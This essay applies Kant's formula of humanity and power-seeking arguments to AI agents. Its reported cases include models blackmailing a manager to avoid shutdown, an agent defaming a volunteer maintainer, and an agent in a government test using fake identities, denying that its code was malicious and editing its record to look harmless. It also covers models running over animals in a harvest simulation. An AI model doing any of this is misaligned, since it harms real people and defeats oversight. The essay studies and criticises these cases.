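Whether an agent should seek power depends partly on its alternatives. Suppose an agent values complete success at 1 and failure at 0, and a bid for power has a 30% chance of succeeding, so the bid is worth 0.3 to it. If it can get 0.8 by cooperating with people, it should cooperate. If people are about to delete it and cooperation is worth only 0.1, the bid is the better choice, even though its goals and abilities haven't changed. Tarsney similarly expects power to tempt an agent less if it already has good prospects without it.

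This gives people some influence over the third premise beyond choosing an agent's goals, because they could leave agents with something worth keeping. Relying on this alone would be unwise, since an agent that is almost certain to win has little to gain from cooperation, however well people treat it. The example also assumes that the agent has lasting goals that deletion would frustrate, which some critics deny about present systems.

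Cappelen and colleagues turn the point into a rough estimate by multiplying three probabilities: that an AI seeks power and self-preservation, that people treat it very badly, and that a catastrophe follows if both happen. With invented values of 50%, 20% and 30%, the result is 3%. They say it is enough for their purposes if this reasoning lowers the chance that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points. Svarc's objections don't refute that modest claim, but it does not come close to showing that destruction is the likely outcome.

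The dispute is partly about whether people would face one powerful system or many. The philosopher Leonard Dung pointed out that aligned AI systems might restrain misaligned ones, a way of surviving that isn't clearly on the list. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. If each system has, say, a 60% chance of being aligned and only one exists, people have a 60% chance of surviving. If many exist and they bargain peacefully, about 60% of the resources go to the aligned ones, and people survive with that share. The advantage of having many systems shrinks or disappears if they fight, if a few misaligned ones can destroy humanity anyway, or if aligning a system also makes it weaker.

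### What is left of the five premises

The first premise is still a forecast. It is a fairly safe one about what companies will try to build, because an agent that can work alone for weeks could replace expensive labour. None of the theorems supports the premise, because they all start by assuming an agent that already has goals or rewards.

The second premise is the most defensible. Having more options is useful for most goals if they require no sacrifice, but we often can't tell which of two positions gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals.

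An AI agent would seek power as a means only if the power is worth the effort and risk to the agent and nothing in its training holds it back. This is most plausible when the gain is small and easy to get, such as a password in an old email, or when near-absolute power is within easy reach. In the wide range of cases in between, where gaining power takes a lot of effort and others can retaliate, the arguments give little basis for predicting what an agent would do.

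The fourth is the weakest as an argument from first principles. Drawing goals at random shows what to expect from an agent we know nothing about, but developers choose an agent's training and can study how it behaves. Training could still leave an agent with goals harmful enough to matter without anyone noticing in time. Estimating how likely that is requires evidence about real systems.

The fifth premise depends on how capable the agents become, what access people give them, and whether anyone can stop them. If an agent can't be deterred and has a good chance of taking control, the third and fifth premises are both more likely to hold, so the two shouldn't be treated as independent.

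## Treating people as mere means, and what AI agents have done to people

An agent that seeks power because power helps with its task (instrumental convergence) will often have to deal with people, since they control most of the passwords, budgets and approvals it could use. Kant's ethics offers a well-known standard for judging how the agent treats them.

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant tells us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". Philosophers call this the formula of humanity. *Never Merely as a Means*, a paper on the role of consent in the formula, finds two duties in it, neither of which seems to allow exceptions: a positive duty to treat people as ends and a negative duty not to use them merely as means.

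The formula doesn't forbid using people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* points out that waiters use customers to get tips, and customers use waiters to get food. On one account, I use you if I intentionally do something to or with you to achieve my end, and I intend your presence or participation to help. A tourist who asks a stranger for directions uses the stranger for their knowledge, and nobody minds. Philosophers disagree about when using someone becomes using them merely as a means.

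### Possible consent and shared ends

Kant's own example of treating someone as a mere means is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, although he has no intention of doing so. Kant objects that the lender "cannot possibly agree" to this treatment and so can't share the end of the action. Philosophers have developed both parts of that objection into tests for when a person is treated as a mere means.

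Under Onora O'Neill's possible-consent test, I use you merely as a means if you can't consent to what I am doing. You can consent only if you could also stop me by refusing. Suppose a repairman lies to a customer about what is wrong with her fridge, and she agrees to an expensive repair. She can't consent to the lie, because she doesn't know about it. A mugger's victim knows what is happening but can't consent either, because the mugger will take the wallet whatever the victim says.

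This test has trouble with a passer-by who tries to restart a collapsed jogger's heart. The jogger cannot consent, yet the passer-by does nothing wrong. The test could be limited to cases where the person using someone has made them unable to consent. But under that version, a man who lies to his sister-in-law to keep his wife's birthday party a surprise treats his sister-in-law merely as a means. It also fails to condemn someone who assaults a victim whom somebody else has drugged.

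The end-sharing test is whether the other person could share the end I am pursuing in using them. On one reading, they can't share my end if it would defeat something they are trying to do and wouldn't give up even if they knew the consequences. A lender who needs his money back to pay the rent can't also aim for the borrower to keep it. The test applies to the borrower's immediate end of keeping the money, because the lender might happily share a further end, such as funding cancer research.

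Competition is a hard case for this test. In a fair match for a title, each player uses the other to win and neither can share the other's end, but neither wrongs the other.

The surprise party passes the end-sharing test because the sister-in-law would be glad for the party to stay secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may be why the lie seems acceptable even though she can't consent to it. The clearest wrongs fail both tests. The saver couldn't have agreed to the false deadline, and she couldn't have shared the end of moving her savings into a fund that was bad for her.

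Pauline Kleingeld looks instead at the policy of whoever is using another person. On her account, I treat you merely as a means if I use you without making that use conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on your actual consent. A doctor who tries an experimental treatment to save an unconscious patient's life is a hard case for this account, since the patient cannot consent. But it is useful for thinking about AI agents, because we can observe how an agent responds when someone refuses.

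### A maintainer who stands between an agent and its score

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source software project, but its maintainers, who are often volunteers, decide which changes to accept. Suppose a developer gives an agent a score of 1 if the maintainers accept its change and 0 if they don't, minus a penalty for the time and computing power the agent uses. The agent can improve the change, explain it, or pressure a maintainer, for example by attacking her in public.

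In the invented figures below, each score is the chance of acceptance minus the charge.

| | The code has a fault | The project doesn't accept code from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the change | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15 |
| Explain the change | 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 |
| Pressure the maintainer | 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 | 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 |
| Give up | 0 | 0 |

An agent that picks the action with the highest score will fix its code when the code has a fault, as a good colleague would. When the project doesn't accept code from AI, improving the code hardly helps, so the agent pressures the maintainer instead, because that scores highest. The score leaves out the maintainer's interests in both cases, which differ only in each action's drawbacks and odds of success.

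The agent's good behaviour in the first column therefore isn't evidence that it would treat her well in the second. Derek Parfit described a gangster who regards a barista as a mere tool and would treat her however suited him. He pays her for a coffee and seems to do nothing wrong. But she is safe only as long as paying remains the easiest way for him to get his coffee.

The developer could add a penalty of 0.5 for harming the maintainer. Pressure would then score −0.30 in the second column, and the agent would explain the change instead. But an agent with enough to gain would still use pressure. If acceptance were worth 10 instead of 1, pressure would score 2.5 − 0.05 − 0.5 = 1.95, while explaining would score 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

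### Tools, obstacles and sources of permission

An agent uses a person as a tool if its plan relies on something the person does, such as approving a change, and treats them as an obstacle if the plan would work just as well without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an usher who pushes a spectator aside to reach a child who is about to fall from a balcony. The usher doesn't use the spectator, because the spectator contributes nothing to the rescue. An agent that smears a maintainer to make her approve its code uses her as a tool, while one that smears her to drive her out of the project treats her as an obstacle.

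A person is a source of permission if their answer settles whether the agent may go ahead. The maintainer has this role because the project gave her the authority to decide. If the agent respects that authority, it stops when she refuses, or at most appeals openly to someone entitled to overrule her. An agent that treats her only as a tool or an obstacle takes her refusal only as a reason to try another method.

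Treating her as a source of permission comes close to meeting Kleingeld's condition, but the charge of 0.5 doesn't achieve it. The sales-report agent didn't meet the condition either. It never deceived or threatened anyone, but it acted as though having the administrator's password meant it had permission.

Such a rule can seem too strict, as Kant's formula does to many philosophers. Some would say that the strong reason against using one person without any possibility of consent is outweighed if doing so would save a million people from a nuclear attack. An agent could face a smaller version of this choice if a maintainer refused an urgent repair to software that hospitals depend on. But if an agent may override a refusal whenever the stakes seem high enough, it has to judge the stakes correctly, and people would have to trust its judgement in the cases where they disagreed with it.

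### Whether software can treat anyone as a means

A critic who thinks that a chatbot without intentions can't manipulate anyone could object to the Kantian language in the same way:

1. To treat someone merely as a means is to act towards them for certain reasons or with a certain attitude.
2. An AI agent has no reasons or attitudes of its own.
3. It therefore can't treat a maintainer as a means, any more than a falling branch can.
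4. If anyone has wronged the maintainer, it is the people who developed the agent or put it to work.

Most philosophical definitions support the first step. On the usual account, using someone requires an intention, and Parfit's definition of a mere means depends on how the one using a person regards them. The conclusion is also useful in practice, because it stops a company from blaming its software for what the company built or failed to supervise.

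Defenders of the Kantian language can grant the second step and describe the agent by its behaviour. A functional goal is an outcome that a system reliably steers towards across varied circumstances, whether or not it has any experience or intention. In this functional sense, an agent treats someone merely as a means when two conditions hold:

- it steers towards its goal through something the person does;
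- the person can't stop this by refusing, because the agent deceives or threatens them.

Investigators could check both conditions against a record of what the agent did. A falling branch meets neither.

This reply has some support in the philosophical literature, which distinguishes accounts that focus on the person being used from accounts that focus on the user. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a salesman who threatens to tell the office that a colleague is a lesbian unless she gets him some sales leads. Almost everyone there already knows, so she takes the threat for a bad joke and gets him the leads willingly. He hasn't treated her merely as a means if only her informed and voluntary consent matters, but he has if what he could reasonably believe matters. The first kind of account is easier to apply to an AI agent because it doesn't require knowing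 what the agent believed.

The functional reply shows that a maintainer can end up in the same position as the victim of a human manipulator, which is reason enough to prevent it. It doesn't refute the critic's fourth step, because it doesn't show that software deserves blame. It also depends on the assumption that agents steer towards outcomes reliably enough to have functional goals, which some researchers dispute.

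### Simulated blackmail in 2025

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether AI models would harm people to protect themselves or reach their goals. According to The Decoder, the models worked as email agents with access to a company's sensitive data and could send messages without human approval. In one scenario, a model learned that a manager was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 drafted an email threatening to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

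In a text-only version of the test, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 96% of the time, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so 80% of the time. VentureBeat's *Anthropic study* gives a range of 65% to 96% for leading models. These models date from 2025 or earlier and their developers have since released newer ones, so the rates aren't estimates for current systems.

The manager was an obstacle to the model's continued operation, and the model tried to use him as a tool by threatening him. Blackmail clearly fails the possible-consent test, because it punishes him for refusing. But the company and the manager were invented, so nobody was harmed.

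Nobody had told the models to act maliciously, but the artificial set-up helps explain the blackmail. The researchers had given the model both a reason to threaten the manager and the secret to do it with, a combination that an ordinary email assistant would rarely come across. Scott Shambaugh, who was the target of an agent's attack in 2026, writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that Anthropic called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely.

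The models may also have been imitating stories. An email about an affair, followed by one about a shutdown, resembles the opening of a thriller, and language models learn from a lot of fiction. Benjamin Wright, one of the Anthropic researchers, described the behaviour to VentureBeat as models independently choosing harmful actions to achieve their goals. A high rate of blackmail fits either explanation. A better test would compare cases in which blackmail could prevent the shutdown with cases in which it couldn't. A model pursuing a goal should blackmail much less often when it has nothing to gain, while a model continuing a familiar story might not.

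### The attack on a volunteer maintainer

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library for the programming language Python, downloaded about 130 million times a month. The project requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the code. In February 2026, he closed a change proposed by MJ Rathbun, an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers.

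The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. It had researched his past work and looked for personal information about him online. The post accused him of prejudice against AI, claimed he felt threatened and was protecting his "little fiefdom", and presented invented details as fact. The agent later posted an apology. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, about a quarter of commenters on the dispute took the agent's side.

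The maintainer and the project were real. The agent's operator came forward anonymously and called it a "social experiment". The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually told it to respond on its own. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

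The agent's instructions explain part of its behaviour. They included a personality description that called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down if it was right. They also told it not to be an "asshole". Shambaugh found the instructions remarkably tame, with none of the tricks people usually need to get a model past its safeguards. The agent could edit the personality description, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared.

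Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. His evidence includes a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity, day and night, with the attack appearing eight hours in. These are one person's estimates, and he was the target. The operator could still have sent an instruction during that stretch, and nobody has independently verified the operator's account.

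Imitation is also a plausible explanation, because angry posts about rejected contributions are common online. Shambaugh accepts that such agents may only be playing characters but says this is irrelevant, just as it doesn't matter whether a man who breaks into your house is a career criminal or just trying out the lifestyle.

He is right about the harm, but how Kant's formula applies depends on why the agent attacked him. If it was trying to shame him into accepting its code, as he believes, it was using him as a tool. If it was only producing the kind of post that usually follows a quarrel, it may not have been using him for anything. The attack would still be unacceptable, since Kant thought that people can wrong others by showing contempt for them without using them.

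### False identities in a government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet.

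Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. But the runs weren't independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. Most of the activity also came from one sustained effort by one agent.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. It then used a false identity to support the denial, and thanked that account for its "independent verification". A summary of the agent's reasoning shows that it had timed the supporting message to look independent. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces a diagram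 of the case from AISI's technical paper.

The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But after the challenge to its code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

The attempt fails both of Kant's tests. The maintainer couldn't consent to pressure from people he didn't know were invented, and because he was trying to keep the software safe, he couldn't share the goal of putting harmful code into it. AISI says the evidence is mixed on whether the agent recognised that it was acting outside a test, and the agent seems to have mistaken the project for part of its task. This may count in the agent's favour if what it could reasonably believe matters. If the account focuses on the maintainer, the verdict is the same either way, since he was a real person and the agent deceived him.

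AISI thinks the agent did this because it was persistently pursuing the task. Nobody had told it either to deceive people or not to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. The mistake doesn't fully explain their behaviour, because agents sometimes did the same thing when they had the information they needed to solve the challenge properly.

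Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when they had internet access and no filters. The set-up explains how they could reach real people and why nothing blocked the attempt. It doesn't fully explain why they chose deception over giving up, since removing a filter doesn't instruct an agent to deceive anyone. Imitation may have contributed, because people who break into computers often pose as someone else, and the models have probably read many accounts of it. But the agent also adapted its story to each new objection, which looks more like pursuing a task than repeating a familiar script.

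METR, a testing organisation, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack on Hugging Face earlier in July seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

### Finding the people responsible

The critic of the Kantian language argues that only developers and users can wrong a maintainer. If so, someone has to be able to find those people. This was difficult in the matplotlib case. The operator was anonymous and had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh says it is impossible in practice to find out whose computer such an agent is running on. He wants rules that require AI agents to be identifiable and traceable to their owners and that make the owners liable, and he wants online platforms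 to be obliged to enforce those rules.

Responsibility was much easier to trace in the government test, because AISI had set the task and reported the incident itself. AISI accepts that its test design partly enabled the behaviour. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also relied on general security monitoring, which detected the problem only after the agent had contacted real people. It is now restricting internet access, introducing monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and checking that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

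Such changes matter because telling an agent to respect a refusal doesn't guarantee that it will. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. Many of those people are volunteers like Shambaugh, who review code in their spare time and may not catch every attempt.

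## Indifference to suffering

The hospital planner didn't deceive or threaten the hip patients. It left them in pain because its target didn't mention pain.

### Four things that people call caring

When we say that someone cares about another person's suffering, we may mean any of four things:

- they recognise it, for example by seeing that a letter comes from someone in pain;
- they describe it with apparent sympathy, as in "I'm so sorry you're going through this";
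- they give it weight in their choices, which means accepting a worse result on something else to reduce it;
- they feel concern.

These usually go together in people, so we tend to infer the last two from the first two. That inference is unsafe with software. Suppose the hospital uses a language model to answer patients' letters. The model could pick out the patients in the worst pain and send them kind, accurate replies. The waiting list would stay the same, because the planner never receives the letters. Sympathetic wording is especially weak evidence if the people who rate a chatbot's replies reward warmth, as they often reward flattery.

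A system can probably also give weight to suffering without feeling concern about it, and the weight is what matters to the patients. A spreadsheet that subtracts five points from a plan for every month a patient spends in pain would move the hip patients up the list, though it presumably feels nothing.

### Why an optimiser ignores what its objective leaves out

The argument that capable AI systems will be indifferent to suffering runs as follows:

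1. A system can be highly intelligent without giving suffering any weight.
2. People have to specify the system's objective or train it in, and they leave things out.
3. The system picks whichever option scores highest on the objective, however bad that option is in other respects.
4. Some of the highest-scoring options cause suffering.
5. The system will therefore cause suffering that nobody wanted.

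The first step applies Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) traces a related idea to David Hume, who thought that reason serves our passions and can't produce them. If he was right, good goals won't appear automatically as a system gets smarter. On the second step, *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) warns that a capable agent with a badly specified goal may work against our values in subtle or even bizarre ways.

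A numerical example illustrates the third step. Suppose plan X yields 100 and causes no suffering, while plan Y yields 101 and causes 50 units of suffering. An agent scores each plan as its yield minus w times the suffering, where w is the weight it gives to suffering. Then X scores 100 and Y scores 101 − 50w, so the agent chooses Y whenever w is below 0.02. An agent that gives suffering no weight therefore chooses Y, accepting 50 units of suffering for a gain of 1.

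Like the penalty for harming the maintainer, a positive weight helps only while the gain is small.

| Yield of plan Y | Weight above which the agent chooses X | Y's score if w = 0.1 | Choice if w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.02 | 96 | X |
| 104 | 0.08 | 99 | X |
| 110 | 0.2 | 105 | Y |
| 150 | 1 | 145 | Y |

A more capable agent may find plans with higher yields, so a weight on suffering that was large enough for an earlier agent may be too small for the new one. Developers could instead forbid any plan that causes suffering, but the hospital could then not perform surgery, which causes pain, so someone has to decide how much suffering is acceptable and for what.

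The argument has limits. If Y yielded only 99, an agent that gave no weight to suffering would choose X, so indifference does the most damage where causing suffering yields more. The orthogonality thesis is also a claim about what is possible, and an online post, *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, objects that people infer from it that hostile AI is likely. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, in which intelligence and goals combine freely in any environment, from a weak one, in which each combination is possible in some environment. Even if the weak version is true, developers may still be able to test systems for indifference and keep indifferent ones out of hospitals.

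### Whether intelligence brings moral insight

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer hoped the ability to reason might lead to moral insight. If so, a very intelligent system might work out that suffering is bad and act accordingly.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for an AI catastrophe uses two different notions of intelligence. An AI that escaped human control would need general intelligence, like ours but greater. The orthogonality thesis, however, is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. They imagine a system built to win at the board game Go that works out that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. This reasoning requires it to think about much more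 than the board, and they ask why it wouldn't also realize that stabbing a human hurts them. They argue that people can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a generally intelligent machine should be able to do the same.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician, replies that the machine could understand all this and still not care. As Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out, it would judge any proposed new goal by the goal it already has, and a Go player that took up protecting people would probably win fewer games. For insight to change its behaviour, three disputed claims must all be true:

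- there are objective moral truths (moral realism);
- a sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them;
- knowing them compels the agent to act on them.

Häggström admits that his reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that such an agent can have a stable final goal, which would be false if all three claims were true. Even if they were true, people might not be safe. If maximising pleasure were the objectively right aim, a superintelligence might have moral reasons to replace human brains with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

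The third claim is hard to reconcile with how people behave. Many of us know that an animal suffered for our dinner and eat it anyway. A defender could say that moral knowledge always gives us some motive, which other desires can outweigh. But then suffering carries only a small weight, which a large enough gain can override.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls it highly unrealistic to separate intelligence from values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a fair point about evolved creatures, but it ties intelligence to the creature's own needs, not to concern for others. A cat can understand how mice behave without caring whether they suffer.

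Müller and Cannon's objection weakens arguments about superintelligence more than it weakens the argument about omitted suffering. The hospital planner needs only instrumental intelligence, and Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable systems of that kind could cause significant damage if people design or use them badly.

### What models inherit from human writing

A more practical objection is that language models learn from human writing, much of which treats suffering as bad, and may pick up human concern in the process. If they do, we can infer little about them from the mere possibility of an indifferent intelligence.

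*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on both sides. It tested 17 models on 1,003 remarks that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models recognised 86% of the remarks as speciesist (discriminating by species) but judged only 34% morally wrong. They condemned remarks about fur most often (49%) and meat least often (28%), which broadly matches Western norms. Many people think eating meat is acceptable, so the low rate of condemnation isn't clearly an error, but it does show that models can recognise a harm without objecting to it.

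In another test, four models were asked to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. They refused 95% of the time when the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin. They more often continued in a neutral or approving tone when it was a pig, cow or chicken.

So models seem to inherit human concern along with its gaps, which are wide even among people who know about the suffering. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) notes that tourists tell researchers they worry about animal welfare and then choose attractions that harm animals.

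### Animals in the way of a task

Brazilek and colleagues tested whether models do the same by having ten of them book trips for customers whose requests never mentioned animal welfare. One customer wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, where the options included a bullfight and a flamenco show. Choosing at random would have avoided the harmful options 65% of the time, and no model did better. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest at 64.7%, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 avoided them 19% of the time.

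These scores exaggerate the models' indifference, because the researchers made a harmful option the closest match to each request. A human travel agent might also have booked the bullfight, but the study didn't test human agents. The models avoided harm 17 to 77 percentage points more often when their instructions said the travel company favours experiences good for "the people, animals, and places" involved. They also avoided harm more often when animal welfare made up a larger share of the public discussion of an activity. This fits the idea that models pick up concern where people express it, though the comparison covers only 13 scenarios.

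In a later experiment, as in the choice between plans X and Y, avoiding harm meant giving something up. In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) had nine models drive tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go round it, which usually took 2 units from a tank of about 200. One version of the instructions told the models that their score would depend partly on their morality, without defining morality. The other version left this out, and neither mentioned animals.

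| Model | Drove over the animal, morality mentioned | Drove over the animal, morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The models almost never hit rocks, which would have damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls. They also didn't need the fuel they saved by running over animals, because no tractor ever ran out. Most of them therefore gave the animals' lives a weight close to zero when the instructions didn't mention morality. In its written reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 called a pig "a living creature" and spent fuel to go around it when the instructions mentioned morality, but called the same pig "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free" when they didn't.

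The instructions told the models to act as though the shift were real, and models that described the task as a game weren't consistently more or less willing to kill. But no pig suffers in a simulation, so the experiment can't rule out that a model would behave better with a real tractor.

Other details of the set-up mattered almost as much. When the researchers turned off Claude Haiku 4.5's step-by-step reasoning, its rate rose from 4.5% to 94.3%, even with morality mentioned. Removing a short section on driving the tractor cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 38.7% to about 4%. The amount of fuel needed to go round had a smaller effect. As it rose from 1 unit to 8, Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 17% to 38.7%, as one would expect of an agent that gives the animals limited weight. GPT-5.6 Terra still spared about 95% of the animals when going round took 8 units.

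The mention of morality also made no significant difference to how much corn the models stole from a neighbour. Brazilek and colleagues suggest this is because the tractor stopped and asked about each animal, whereas nothing drew attention to the theft. The travel bookings likewise tested whether a model would consider a harm that nobody had pointed out. Of the four models in both experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best at booking trips and worst at sparing animals in the tractor's path. So a model doesn't seem to give suffering a fixed weight that a single test could reveal.

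An answer to an ethics question is even weaker evidence, since a model gives up nothing by saying that animals matter. If an agent gives up 2 units of fuel to spare a pig, its choice at least shows that the pig's life was worth 2 units or more to it in that situation, though the reason may have been the score. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 that the treatment of animals would count towards the score, both drove over fewer than 1% of them.

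Less evidence exists on how much weight agents give to other parties' interests when no animals are involved. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of agents built on Llama 3.3 70B made risky decisions together. The agents gave less weight to their partner's preferences than people did, and were more likely to compromise when it increased their own rewards. Judgements about who was responsible for the outcome predicted who would compromise among people, but not among the agents. The experiment covered only one model, and both partners were always AI agents.

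### Replies to people in crisis

A chatbot's reply to someone in despair can help or hurt them. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) describes an audit of five models, based on more than 2,000 user messages sorted into six kinds of crisis. The audit found that a "non-negligible" share of the replies were inappropriate or harmful, especially those about self-harm and suicidal thoughts. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) summarises a study of six models by Santos and colleagues, in which many replies followed safe practice but few models consistently offered practical support or kept the conversation open.

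In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) worked with 43 therapists and trainees to examine the second problem in one freely available model, OLMo-2-32b. The more signs of suicide risk a user gave, the less likely the model was to invite them to keep talking, which is the opposite of good clinical practice. Judd and colleagues warn that this could leave people feeling abandoned or discourage them from seeking more help.

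The model's replies changed as the signs of danger increased, so a failure to recognise distress probably isn't the whole explanation. Training may penalise harmful sentences more reliably than it penalises leaving someone isolated, in which case the objective would not account for the person's isolation. The study didn't test this, and current models may behave differently from the 2025 model it examined.

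These evaluations show whether a reply suits the person's needs, which matters a great deal. They show less about how much weight the model gives to the person's suffering, because a helpful reply usually doesn't conflict with the model's other goals. A stricter test would introduce such a conflict, for example by telling the chatbot to keep conversations short or to sell a subscription, and then check whether it kept supporting a user who was thinking about suicide.

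### The comparison with psychopathy

An AI that writes sympathetically about suffering and then ignores it may sound like a psychopath. Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes shallow emotions, a lack of remorse and a readiness to exploit people. The comparison helps explain how someone could describe another person's pain accurately, or even use it to charm them, without being moved by it. It is also relevant to Müller and Cannon's question of whether an agent could have moral insight without moral motivation, but it doesn't settle the question, because philosophers disagree about how well psychopaths understand morality.

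Comparing an AI system to a psychopath is misleading about the role of feeling. We tend to explain a psychopath's disregard for others by what he fails to feel, but software can give weight to suffering without feeling anything, as the spreadsheet that moves the hip patients up the list does. Even if someone could establish that an AI system lacks feeling, that wouldn't tell us how it treats people.

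Psychopathy is also a fairly stable trait, whereas GPT-5.6 Terra went from sparing nearly every animal to sparing none when the researchers removed the mention of morality. Calling either behaviour the model's true character would be misleading. A psychopath also has desires, perhaps for money or excitement, while the planner needs only a target that omits pain. When models in the harvest experiment drove over animals they could have avoided without any loss, Brazilek and colleagues saw nonchalance in the transcripts rather than cruelty.

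Häggström's comparison to a drug addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for his next dose fits the arithmetic better. The addict may love his mother, but his craving outweighs her interests, just as a yield of 110 outweighs 50 units of suffering for an agent that gives suffering a weight of 0.1.

### Suffering on a vast scale

In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) consider the most extreme version of the problem, suffering risks, which they define as outcomes that would cause severe suffering on an astronomical scale. They argue that these outcomes are about as severe and as probable as human extinction, and think superintelligent AI could either cause one or help prevent it.

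The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* divides s-risks into those that arise by accident from large-scale projects, those that someone intends, and those that occur naturally. The argument about omitted suffering applies to the accidental kind, but with many more victims. For example, an AI might simulate billions of minds to improve its plans while pursuing an objective that doesn't depend on whether they suffer.

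Nobody knows whether simulated minds could suffer, or whether an AI will ever control enough resources to create so many. There are no past cases to estimate the probability from, so the comparison with extinction rests on argument alone. The severity of the outcome also depends on how one weighs suffering against happiness, and philosophers disagree about this. The accidental kind would occur only if suffering, or something that produces it, were useful to the AI. Otherwise, an AI indifferent to suffering would have no more reason to cause it than to prevent it.

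## The objection that present systems have no goals

A hospital planner can neglect pain without wanting anything. The argument about power is different, because it starts from agents that pursue goals over long periods, and many critics say that no present system does so. Their objection comes in at least five versions:

- language models only predict text;
- they play characters, and any goals belong to the characters;
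- they lack the drives that evolution gave animals;
- they behave too inconsistently to be pursuing anything;
- their apparent goals come from the tests researchers put them through.

These versions need separate answers. A model could choose very consistently between options, for example, and still have no drive to stay switched on.

### Three accounts of what a goal is

On the most demanding account, a goal is a conscious desire, so a system has goals only if it feels something like wanting. A second account requires something inside the system that represents an outcome and guides its actions towards it. The third, interpretationism, which is associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, holds that a system has goals if treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires is the best way to explain and predict what it does. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have examined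 ChatGPT from this point of view.

Interpretationism can seem too generous, because we could say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees. A common answer is that talk of wanting adds nothing here to the simple rule that the heating comes on below 20. Saying that a chess program wants to win adds a lot, because we can often guess its next move by asking what would help it win, without knowing its code.

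The accounts give different verdicts on a chatbot that answers a question about savings and an agent trained by reinforcement on long programming tasks.

| | The chatbot | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious desire | Unknown. It may write "I want to help" only because people write such things | Unknown. Persistence doesn't show feeling |
| Internal representation | Possibly, for the length of a reply | More likely, because it has to keep track of one task over many steps |
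| Best explanation | "It is trying to give a helpful answer" predicts a lot within the conversation and little outside it | "It is trying to make the code pass its tests" also predicts what it does when its first attempt fails |

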